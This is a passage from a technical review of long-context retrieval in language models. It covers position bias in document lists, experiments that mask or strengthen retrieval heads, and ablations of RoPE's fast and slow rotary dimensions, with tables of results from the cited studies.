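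The eight models included encoders, decoders and one decoder without positional encoding, so no single architectural feature can explain the pattern. But search models don't generate answers, and compressing a whole document into one vector may create its own position effects.

*Make Position Uninformative* extends the argument to models that answer questions from a list of documents. If $r_j$ is the probability that an ideally trained model gives to document $j$ being the one with the answer, then

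$$\log r_j = \log \pi(j) + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c,$$

where $\pi(j)$ is how often the answer was in slot $j$ during training. $F_1(x_j)$ measures how common documents like $x_j$ are among those with answers, and $F_{0,j}(x_j)$ how common they are among the wrong documents in slot $j$. The constant $c$ is the same for every slot.

Position can therefore become useful evidence even if the answer is equally likely to be in any slot. Search programs put the most convincing wrong documents first. Suppose a certain kind of document makes up 20% of the documents with answers, 10% of the wrong documents in slot 1 and 2% of the wrong documents in slot 20. That kind is then twice as common among documents with answers as among wrong documents in slot 1, and ten times as common as among those in slot 20, so the model should give the same document five times as much weight in slot 20.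 If the wrong documents are shuffled and the answer's slot is random, position carries no information and the ideal model ignores it.

The experiments changed only the order of Vicuna-7B's training documents, and the accuracy curve tilted as predicted. Training with documents in search order tilted it towards the end of the list, and reversing that order tilted it back. Placing answers only in slots 11 to 20 produced the strongest tilt towards the end. The table shows percentage accuracy with twenty documents, as judged by another language model.

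| Training | First slot | Average of slots 5, 10 and 15 | Last slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 |
| Correct answers, wrong documents in search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Correct answers, wrong documents shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Model's own answers, wrong documents shuffled | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 |

Shuffling the wrong documents raised accuracy by nine points in the first slot and barely changed it in the middle. The last row shows a model trained to reproduce the answer it gave when it read only the right document. Training used 2,287 examples and took 51 minutes on one GPU. In twelve comparisons across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the same method raised accuracy at the worst position by 5 to 15 points. In three of the resulting curves, accuracy did not vary significantly with position.

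Vicuna's curve in the last row still rises towards the end, and further tests showed that RoPE caused this slope. Reducing the rotation per token across the documents flattened the retrained model's curve but deepened the original model's U-shaped curve. Retraining had removed the advantage at the start, which had hidden a penalty for distance.

These results count against the view that the architecture alone is enough to produce a U-shaped accuracy curve. The retrained models kept their causal masks and residual connections, as did the GPT-2 models that recalled all 64 nouns almost perfectly. Chowdhury theorizes that the U is present in untrained networks, but does not claim that training can never overcome it. In *Make Position Uninformative*, the causal mask gave the same extra attention to early tokens before and after retraining, but the model had learned to outweigh this bias with stronger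 signals from the documents' content. Retraining can flatten the curve, but this does not show that the original training data created it.

Other retraining methods have had mixed results. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to give the answer they gave when the relevant document came first, even when it appeared later. Mistral-7B's accuracy on Wikipedia questions rose from 60.7% to 71.3% when the relevant document was tenth, and fell from 72.5% to 70.5% when it was first. *Make Position Uninformative* adapted the method to Vicuna-7B with a small training budget, and average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

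In the largest of these studies, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model from Tencent, through continued training on 200 billion tokens. Three quarters of the data came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. They measured the perplexity of the correct answer in a needle test. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was highest when the needle was 30 to 80% of the way through, and this weakness shrank as training went on. Ordinary needle accuracy stayed at 100% after 50 billion tokens, but perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion, so a perfect score can hide a remaining position effect.

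Liang and colleagues also slowed RoPE's rotations when this training began, but that one-time change cannot easily explain the gradual improvement that followed. The model was also getting more training, longer inputs and different data, and the run does not show which of these improved its performance on the middle of the input.

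## Switching off retrieval heads

A model has to find a fact in its input and copy it, and a small group of attention heads, called retrieval heads, may do most of this finding and copying. Wu and colleagues first described these heads in a 2024 paper, in which they developed a way to identify them and then switched them off.

### How a head earns its score

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step each head gives its largest attention weight to some earlier token. Wu and colleagues count a head as copying when that earlier token lies inside the needle and is identical to the token the model writes. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

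$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

The example needle recommends eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model reproduces them all. A head that attends most to the right token at nine of the ten steps scores 0.9, while a head that does so only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2.

At each step, only the token that a head attends to most counts toward its score. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the right token and 45% to the attention sink scores nothing, but a head that gives the right token 5% scores a point if no other token gets more.

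For each model, the team combined three sets of questions, needles and haystacks with 20 input lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle depths. They averaged each head's score over these tests, about 600 in all, and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. This threshold is low, since a head could pass by copying the whole needle in one test out of nine and nothing in the others. Even so, only 3 to 6% of heads passed in the models tested, which included versions of Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5. Between 45 and 73% of heads scored zero.

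The score's definition limits its use in explaining failures. A head counts as copying a token only if the model writes that token, so when the model answers with something else entirely, every head scores zero, wherever it was attending. A low score in a failed trial is therefore partly a result of the wrong answer, and researchers have to examine the attention itself to learn what went wrong.

### What masking does to the answer

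Wu and colleagues then ran a new set of needle tests with the highest-scoring heads masked. With about 50 heads masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the scores far less.

They describe three kinds of error:

- **Partial retrieval.** The model gives part of the needle and leaves out the rest, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park. This began when the team masked the strongest heads, those with scores above about 0.4, leaving weaker heads that each copied only some of the tokens.
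- **Invention.** The model writes a fluent answer that is not in the text, such as a suggestion to go to the beach. The retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink. These errors became more common as the team masked more heads.
- **Copying from the wrong passage.** The heads were active but attended to an irrelevant part of the haystack. This happened even in models with no heads masked.

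The last kind of failure is the most informative about ordinary failures because the model was intact. It suggests that a head can work normally and still attend to the wrong text. Invention is harder to interpret because the attention to the first token may result from the failure rather than cause it.

The effect extended beyond needle tests. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

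In June 2026, Cengizhan Bayram, an independent researcher, repeated the masking test on two newer models in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* The test used 50 samples at each input length (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens), and both models scored perfectly before masking.

| Model | Heads masked | Accuracy, retrieval heads masked | Accuracy, random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
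| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The contrast with random heads is strong evidence that OLMo-2 needs some or all of these 87 heads to copy a passcode. Two details weaken this evidence slightly. An answer counts as correct only if all five characters are right, so a score of zero could include many partial retrievals. Bayram describes the control heads only as random non-retrieval heads, so the two sets may lie in different layers, which might explain part of the difference.

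Qwen2.5 still found more than half of the passcodes. Either the detector had missed some of the heads that matter or other heads took over, as they did in the experiments on the Hydra effect. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found evidence for both in Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 13 heads met the copying criterion at each step of the answer, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The active heads also changed quickly. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% were active at both.

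Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying at a given step, then masked those heads and ran the step again. This reduced accuracy much more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. When they masked up to 20 of the heads that were copying, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0, even though other heads began to copy, including several of the 20 with the highest averages. The comparison favours the heads picked at each step, because the experimenters chose them after seeing which token the model was about to write. Still, a fixed list of retrieval heads leaves out many that do the copying in a particular case.

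### Why detectors choose different heads

A head can also contribute to retrieval without copying anything, as in the earlier "Eiffel Tower" example from Gema and colleagues, who find such heads by their effect on the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, look instead at how much attention a head pays from the question to the evidence:

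$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\; \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij},$$

where $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the passages that contain the evidence, and $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. If the question's tokens give the evidence 30% of their attention on average, the head scores 0.3. Unlike the copying score, this measure uses the size of the weights and doesn't depend on what the model answers.

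The query-focused heads were identified using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories, while the copying heads were identified using needle tests. Surprisingly, masking the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail almost completely on needle tests, whereas masking the top 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline. One possible reason is that a model has to locate the needle before any head can copy it, though the masking test does not establish this order.

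Other detection methods identify different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures attention from the answer's tokens to the whole relevant document. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads for ranking passages by relevance.

| Model | Lists compared | Heads per list | Heads in both |
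|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying and query-focused | 32 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying and query-focused | 64 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying and contrastive | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Query-focused and contrastive | 8 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Copying and attention from the answer | 20 | 5 |

Two random lists of 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B would share about one, so an overlap of eight is well above chance, but it still leaves three-quarters of each list different. Sampling noise is not the main reason for the differences, since when Zhang and colleagues ran their own detector on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting lists of 64 heads shared at least 50. Both the scoring rule and the test material matter. On needle tests, the query-focused score found a more useful set of heads than the copying score did, and using it on realistic questions usually gave a better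 set still.

Even two measures of copying can disagree. To save computation, Bayram's detector measures each head's attention only once, where the answer begins. A stricter version feeds the model the correct answer and checks the attention at each answer token. Of the heads that either method identified, both identified 47% in OLMo-2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5. The number of heads that pass also depends on the threshold and the input lengths. Which heads count as retrieval heads therefore depends partly on the test, and a masking result applies to the particular heads the experimenters masked.

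Position can also distort a detector's scores. A head that always gives 30% of its attention to the first passage would score well whenever the evidence was there. To prevent this, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures each head's attention once with the real question and once with an uninformative one. It then subtracts the second figure from the first, so the head in the example would score zero. This helps identify heads that respond to the question, but it also removes from the score the preference for certain positions that might explain why models miss facts in the middle.

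### When the heads form

Retrieval heads appear to form before a model learns to handle long inputs. Wu and colleagues found that a base model's retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those of its later versions, including versions trained further on long texts. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Extending the context window therefore seems to reuse existing heads, so a model that fails on long inputs probably still has some retrieval heads.

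To see how retrieval heads develop, Bayram counted the heads that passed the test in 45 versions of OLMo-2, saved between 84 billion and 3.9 trillion training tokens. The count stayed at around 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then increased about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. The increase came at around step 480,000, far later than attention sinks appeared in Gu and colleagues' small model.

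These figures come from a single training run and are not very stable. At step 700,000 the count briefly fell to 112. The released OLMo-2 model had only 87 retrieval heads in the masking experiment, so either the details of the test or later training must make a large difference. The data also don't show when the first retrieval heads appeared, because the earliest saved version already had about 100. The sudden rise would be more informative if accuracy by needle position were reported with it, since a model with three times as many retrieval heads might be expected to miss fewer facts in the middle of the input.

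### Training that strengthens them

If weak retrieval heads cause errors, strengthening them should help. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried this with a method called RetMask. They collected a model's answers to ordinary user requests, both with the model intact and with its retrieval heads masked. They then used direct preference optimisation, a standard training technique, to make the intact model's own answers more probable relative to those of the masked version.

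The comparison groups received the same kind of training, except that their rejected answers came from models with other heads masked. The table gives scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Heads masked to produce the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Recall | Citing sources | Ranking passages | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
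| No extra training | 46.4 | 95.1 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 44.7 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 96.4 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 45.9 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.2 | 96.7 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 45.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.7 | 95.4 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 45.6 |

Llama's average rose by 2.3 points, and training against random heads could explain less than one point of that gain. The method raised the citation score by 70%, but only from 3.1 to 5.3. In Qwen3, training against random heads did slightly better than the method at this length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker result to Qwen3's retrieval ability being spread over more heads, so masking some of them harms the answers less. They saw this pattern across four models, which is too few to rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

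In Llama, the training raised the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads it targeted by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the gains on long inputs did not come from practice with long texts.

This is still not a rescue in the sense used here. Training changed the whole model, so stronger retrieval heads may have accompanied the improvement without causing it. Ma and Okazaki also compared average scores rather than starting from questions the model had failed because it missed a fact. Scores barely improved on the recall tests, which most resemble those used to find the heads, and were slightly higher after training against other heads. At 95%, though, they had little room to rise. A more direct test would return the 40 heads to their original weights after training and check whether the gains disappeared.

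### Raising attention when models fail

Zhu and colleagues came closer to a rescue, using Nelson Liu's twenty-document test. They tested Llama-3.2-3B with the answer document in position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. To exclude questions that were too hard for the model, they compared right and wrong answers only on questions it had answered correctly when given the answer document alone.

The model's strongest head gave the answer document 29% of its attention when the model was right and 11% when it was wrong. In the wrong answers, the most-attended wrong document received 20%. The next four heads followed the same pattern. In four of the five heads, the attention sink received slightly less attention when the model was wrong, so the missing attention had gone to competing documents. This resembles Wu and colleagues' cases of copying from the wrong passage more than their cases of invention, probably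 because the other documents were relevant to the question, unlike the filler in a needle test.

The difference in attention is a correlation, and a model that has started to write a wrong answer would naturally attend to the document it came from. The team therefore raised the attention directly. If a head gave the answer document a total weight of $\pi$, they changed it to

$$\pi' = \pi^{\tau}, \qquad 0 < \tau < 1,$$

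and reduced the other weights to keep the sum at 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.80. Doing this in the top 20 heads, about 3% of the total, raised accuracy from 59% to 92%. Lowering the attention in the same heads reduced accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% that the model achieved with no answer document at all. Fewer than 20 random heads made almost no difference, although Zhu and colleagues report that control for a milder setting, $\tau = 0.3$.

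This is good causal evidence that more attention from a few heads is enough to correct most of these errors. It doesn't show that too little attention caused them. The experimenters used their knowledge of which document held the answer to steer the heads towards it, and accuracy rose above the 85% that the model reached when given only that document, so the intervention did more than restore normal reading. Enough added attention to the right document could also make up for a fault elsewhere, such as a poor representation of the question.

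Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that does not require the answer's location. They learned a fixed vector for each head's queries and another for its keys, which together moved attention from the sink to relevant text. Accuracy rose from 59% to 67%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the model has to tell relevant documents from similar ones, which the experimenters did for it in the earlier version.

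Transplanting retrieval heads' outputs between models gives a similar result. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended the context windows of two models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training them on either real or artificial questions. On a longer version of the multi-document test, Llama-3-8B scored 0.83 after training on real questions and at most 0.49 after training on artificial ones. The weaker models often had many of the same retrieval heads as the stronger ones. Inserting those heads' outputs from a stronger model improved a weaker one, so having the right heads was not enough unless they also worked well.

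In some failures, however, the heads do find the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used query-focused heads to choose the five chapters most relevant to each claim about a book. These included 95% of the needed chapters for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and 98% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. But when the models judged the claims from those chapters alone, the small one scored 24% and the large one 74%. The small model scored about the same with the whole book, at 25%, so its main difficulty came after retrieval. The large model improved from 64%, though the much shorter input may have helped in other ways.

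Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, tried to use what the heads find without shortening the input. In their test, a model must follow a path through a long list of links by finding the right link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the share of attention they gave it fell sharply. This ranking measure is lenient, since the top 5% of 1,000 links would contain 50.

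Ye and colleagues then used these heads to select tokens at each step and raised the attention logits of those tokens in every head of the model. At 16,000 tokens, the share of complete paths that Qwen3-8B got right rose from 19% to 33%, compared with 20% when they used random heads. At 32,000 tokens, it rose only from 1% to 2%, though the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21% to 33%. This partial improvement supports weak attention as one cause of errors that grow with length. It is better evidence than the version in which the experimenters identified the answer, because it used only the model's own signals.

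The audio experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest a different fault. When the model had forgotten a background sound, the researchers replaced one of its deep-layer representations with one from another trial. This corrected most of the errors if the replacement came from a correctly answered trial with the same sound, but not if it came from a trial with a different sound or from another failed trial with the same sound. They conclude that the representation had failed, not attention. But a deep-layer representation from a successful trial may already contain something close to the answer, in which case inserting it would bypass retrieval.

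None of these results shows whether retrieval heads work differently for facts in the middle of the input than for facts at its ends. Masking shows only that successful models need certain heads to copy a fact. Wu and colleagues averaged their retrieval scores over all ten depths, and Zhu and colleagues pooled the five slots in both their attention measurements and their rescue. Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy by needle depth after masking, but those plots don't show how much attention the needle received in the intact model.

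The twenty-document experiment could be adapted to test whether models miss facts in the middle because retrieval heads attend less to them. Researchers would measure how much attention the 20 heads give the answer document in each slot. They would then place the document in the tenth slot and raise the heads' attention to match what they give it in the first. If accuracy in the two slots became equal, weak attention from these heads would explain the original difference. RoPE, the causal mask, competing text or training could still be causing the weak attention.

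## Removing rotary frequencies from retrieval heads

Switching off a whole retrieval head shows that a model depends on the head, but not how the head finds the right token. In models with RoPE, researchers can test this by removing only the fast-rotating or only the slow-rotating pairs of dimensions from the head. These experiments also bear on the idea that models miss facts because RoPE makes attention fade with distance.

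### Fast and slow pairs

A head with $d$ dimensions has $d/2$ pairs, numbered from $i = 0$. RoPE turns pair $i$ by $\theta_i$ radians per token, so the pair completes a full turn every $\lambda_i$ tokens:

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_i} = 2\pi\, b^{2i/d}.$$

The developer chooses the base $b$. The usual value was 10,000, and Meta raised it to 500,000 for Llama 3. A head with 128 dimensions then has these wavelengths, in tokens:

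| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,400 |
| 48 | 6,300 | 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) points out that many slow pairs never complete a turn during training. In Llama-2, which uses a base of 10,000 and was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete one.

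For a query and a key that are $\Delta$ tokens apart, the attention logit adds up one wave per pair. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes it as a sum of cosines and sines, which is equivalent to

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos(\theta_i \Delta + \varphi_i).$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the two-dimensional vectors that pair $i$ forms in the query and the key, and $\varphi_i$ is the angle between them before RoPE rotates them. The vectors' lengths and $\varphi_i$ depend on the content of the two tokens. Distance enters the formula only through $\theta_i \Delta$.

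### Whether attention fades with distance

Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced RoPE in 2021 and listed among its advantages that attention decays as tokens move apart. Their argument assumes that the query and key point in the same direction in every pair, as they do if all their entries are 1. Every $\varphi_i$ is then zero, so every cosine is at its maximum at distance zero. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs go out of phase and partly cancel, so the logit tends to fall. Developers later justified larger bases by arguing that they slow this decay.

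Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, reply that trained queries and keys need not start out aligned. At base 10,000, for example, the slowest pair turns by 54 degrees over 8,192 tokens. This rotation lowers the cosine between the two arrows from 1 to 0.58 if they start out aligned, but raises it from 0.58 to 1 if they start out 54 degrees apart in the opposite direction.

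Barbero and colleagues proved more generally that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest attention at exactly that distance. They also proved that if the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers from a bell curve, the average logit is zero at every distance. These results show that RoPE's formula does not by itself make attention decay with distance, which fits Chowdhury's finding that removing RoPE from an untrained network hardly changed its influence curve. They don't describe what a trained model does, since trained vectors are neither all ones nor random.

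This criticism does not rule out a narrower kind of decay. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) argues that a head becomes less able to favour similar tokens over random ones as the distance grows. If a similar key is the query plus random noise, its expected advantage over a random key is proportional to $\sum_i \cos(\theta_i \Delta)$, the same sum as when all entries are 1. A larger base keeps this sum high over longer distances. According to the paper, a model with too small a base can keep a low perplexity on long texts but lose the ability to retrieve from them. However, a head learns its queries and keys separately and can give them different starting angles, so training can work around this tendency.

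Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the input grows, RoPE loses even its preference for nearby tokens, becoming no more likely to favour a near position than a much farther one. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. In both cases the probability of failure approaches one half. Raising RoPE's base makes tokens easier to tell apart but makes positions harder to distinguish. With a base of 500,000, moving a key by one token rotates the slowest pair of dimensions by only about 1/400,000 of a radian. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) notes that this insensitivity to small shifts in position can hurt tasks in which the model has to find the item just before or just after a target.

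The proof by Du and colleagues gives a reason why long inputs would cause errors, but not why errors would cluster in the middle. If RoPE no longer favours nearby positions, it cannot by itself produce the advantage that tests consistently find at the end of the input. The proof describes what happens as input length grows without bound and ignores the input's content, so it does not show how much of the problem appears at the lengths people use. However, the team's experiments suggest that adding heads and layers does not remove the problem.

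Measurements of trained models don't show a steady decay either. Chen, Lv and colleagues found in *HoPE* that attention falls with distance only locally and forms a U shape over the whole input. They traced the U shape to components that models learn in training. A plain distance penalty would not produce this shape, though the finding concerns attention weights, not the accuracy of answers.

### How trained heads use the two speeds

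To find which pairs matter in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues measured the average arrow lengths in each layer on ten quotations from Shakespeare. They used length because a pair can add no more to the logit than the product of its two arrow lengths. The slow pairs had by far the longest arrows. Fast pairs had notably long arrows mainly in the first and last layers, in heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token, regardless of the text. Fast rotation works well for these heads because a shift of one token is enough to misalign the arrows.

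Fast rotation makes it harder for a head to find a fact. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) reason that a needed fact may be at almost any distance from the question, so a fast-rotating pair of dimensions may be at almost any angle when the head compares the two. No choice of query and key makes that pair help at every distance.

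In one test, a small model learned to look up values by their keys, which were in random positions. With RoPE, the model learned small weights for the dimensions that RoPE rotates quickly, and removing those dimensions barely changed its error. Removing the slowly rotating ones raised the error sharply. The same model trained without RoPE showed neither pattern, so RoPE caused the imbalance in this setting.

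### Masking slow dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama then ran three language models on Nelson Liu's twenty-document test. They counted a head as a retrieval head if, excluding the start token, more than half of its attention from the question and answer went to the instruction and documents. They zeroed the fastest- or slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in these heads. The table gives percent accuracy by the position of the document containing the answer.

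| Model | Dimensions zeroed | 1st slot | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| | Fastest 32 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| | Slowest 16 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| | Slowest 32 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| | Fastest 32 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| | Slowest 16 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| | Slowest 32 | 29.9 | 33.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
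| | Fastest 32 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| | Slowest 16 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| | Slowest 32 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing the fastest quarter of the dimensions made little difference, except for a six-point drop in Qwen when the document was in the tenth slot. Llama and Qwen were severely impaired by the loss of just the slowest eighth. In Llama and OLMo, the damage depended on the document's distance from the question. Without the 16 slowest dimensions, both models answered about as well as before when the document was next to the question, but much worse when it was first or tenth.

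Llama lost 47 points in the first slot and 36 in the tenth, so the damaged model was worst at the start and the pattern was not U-shaped. If intact models miss facts in the middle because their slow dimensions are weak, weakening those dimensions further should reduce performance more in the middle than at the start.

Qwen also failed to retrieve the last document, which suggests broader damage. The experiment did not test random dimensions or other heads for comparison, so its results can't distinguish a loss of retrieval from general damage to the model. Masking the slow dimensions also lowered scores on school mathematics problems, which don't require long inputs.

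### Controls and replications

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, which also contains the whole-head masking experiments described earlier, adds the missing comparisons. Zeroing 16 dimensions in a single head of OLMo-2 had no effect, because the intact model found every needle and changing one head among many made too little difference. Cengizhan Bayram therefore zeroed the same dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads together. The test used 200 inputs of 4,096 tokens each, with the needle halfway through.

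Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in the retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.885, and three repetitions with different random samples averaged the same. Perplexity on ordinary text of the same length rose by only 0.9%, so the damage was largely specific to retrieval. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 when the experimenter instead zeroed the 16 fastest dimensions, 16 random ones, or the 16 with the largest query weights. It also stayed there when the experimenter zeroed the slowest dimensions in 30 other heads in the same layers.

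Zeroing more dimensions in the 30 retrieval heads gave a steep dose-response:

| Dimensions zeroed, of 128 | Accuracy, slowest zeroed | Accuracy, random zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

The row for 32 dimensions shows the clearest contrast. Removing a random quarter of the dimensions had little effect, even though it included on average eight of the slowest 32, whereas removing the slowest quarter caused almost complete failure. These figures come from one run. The comparison with other heads removed only 16 dimensions, so it doesn't show how specific the effect of larger removals is to retrieval heads.

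In Qwen2.5-7B, the same treatment with 16 dimensions cut accuracy to 0.31 on average over three runs. The effect was less selective, as accuracy fell to 0.92 when the other heads lost these dimensions, and perplexity rose by about 10%. With the same 30 heads, accuracy fell to 0.22 on inputs of 8,192 tokens, compared with 0.28 at 4,096 tokens in the matching run. This difference is consistent with retrieval depending more on the slow dimensions as inputs grow, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

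An experiment that covers too few heads can miss a large effect. In Mistral-7B, the effect at first seemed absent because the 30 heads tested were only 31% of its detected retrieval heads. Bayram found that zeroing the slowest dimensions lowered accuracy more than zeroing the fastest, by 0.005 with 31% of the heads, 0.225 with 62% and 0.69 with all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was 0.045 with 30% of the heads, 0.585 with half and 0.975 with all.

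When the experiment covered half the detected heads, the gap was significant in all five models, including Google's Gemma-2-9B. It ranged from 0.125 to 0.72, but comparisons between models are unreliable because the gap depends on how well the detector works. In one run on Mistral, zeroing the slow dimensions of supposedly unrelated heads destroyed retrieval. With the stricter detector described earlier, zeroing the slow dimensions of the detected heads reduced accuracy to zero, while doing the same in other heads left it at 1.00.

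Bayram also checked whether a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. It did not go with fewer of them:

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

OLMo-2 had nearly twice as many retrieval heads as Llama-3.1 with the same rotary base, so other differences matter more. Because the four models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the base, though it can contradict a simple rule that larger bases suppress retrieval heads.

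### What the slow dimensions carry

In these tests, the slow dimensions seem to rotate too little to encode long-range position, which is the role Bayram gives them. OLMo-2's 32 slowest dimensions form 16 pairs, and the fastest pair completes a turn every 118,000 tokens. It turns by about 6 degrees between a needle halfway through 4,096 tokens and the question at the end, and the other 15 pairs turn less. If a pair's query and key vectors start out aligned, the rotation lowers its contribution to the attention score by less than 1%.

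Over such a distance, these dimensions hold almost no information about position. They are useful because they let the head compare content with hardly any interference from distance, as Barbero and colleagues also suspected from studying Gemma. Zeroing them removes the content as well as the rotation, so the resulting damage is not evidence that the rotation mattered.

Separating the effects of rotation and content requires removing the rotation while keeping the content. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues did this in several models at inference time. The models had a band of dimension pairs with unusually long vectors, and removing the rotation from all pairs that rotate more slowly than that band had little effect on performance. This result does not cover the band itself, where much of the matching may take place.

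Barbero and colleagues instead removed slow rotations before training, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs never rotated. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE and 4.859 for no rotation. On a second dataset, the difference from ordinary RoPE was negligible. Ordinary prediction within 8,000 tokens therefore did not depend on the slowest rotations, but perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can find a single fact.

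Retrieval heads thus depend on slow pairs, which largely spare them the penalty for distance. This counts more against distance decay as the cause of their failures than for it. The protection is limited because slow pairs still rotate. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, the fastest of OLMo-2's 16 slow pairs would turn by 305 degrees, and the slowest by 14. Barbero and colleagues proved that in a long enough input, rotation prevents a head with a single pair from keeping nearly all its attention on a chosen token. This could produce errors that grow with length, but it does not favor the start of the input over the middle. Bayram's frequency tests could not have detected an advantage for the start, because they placed every needle at the halfway point.

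### Squeezing positions together

If distance decay causes the loss in the middle, making the distances look smaller should reduce it. In *Found in the Middle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this without retraining by dividing each token's position by a ratio $r$ before applying RoPE. With $r = 1.5$, tokens 1,500 positions apart get the rotation normally used for 1,000.

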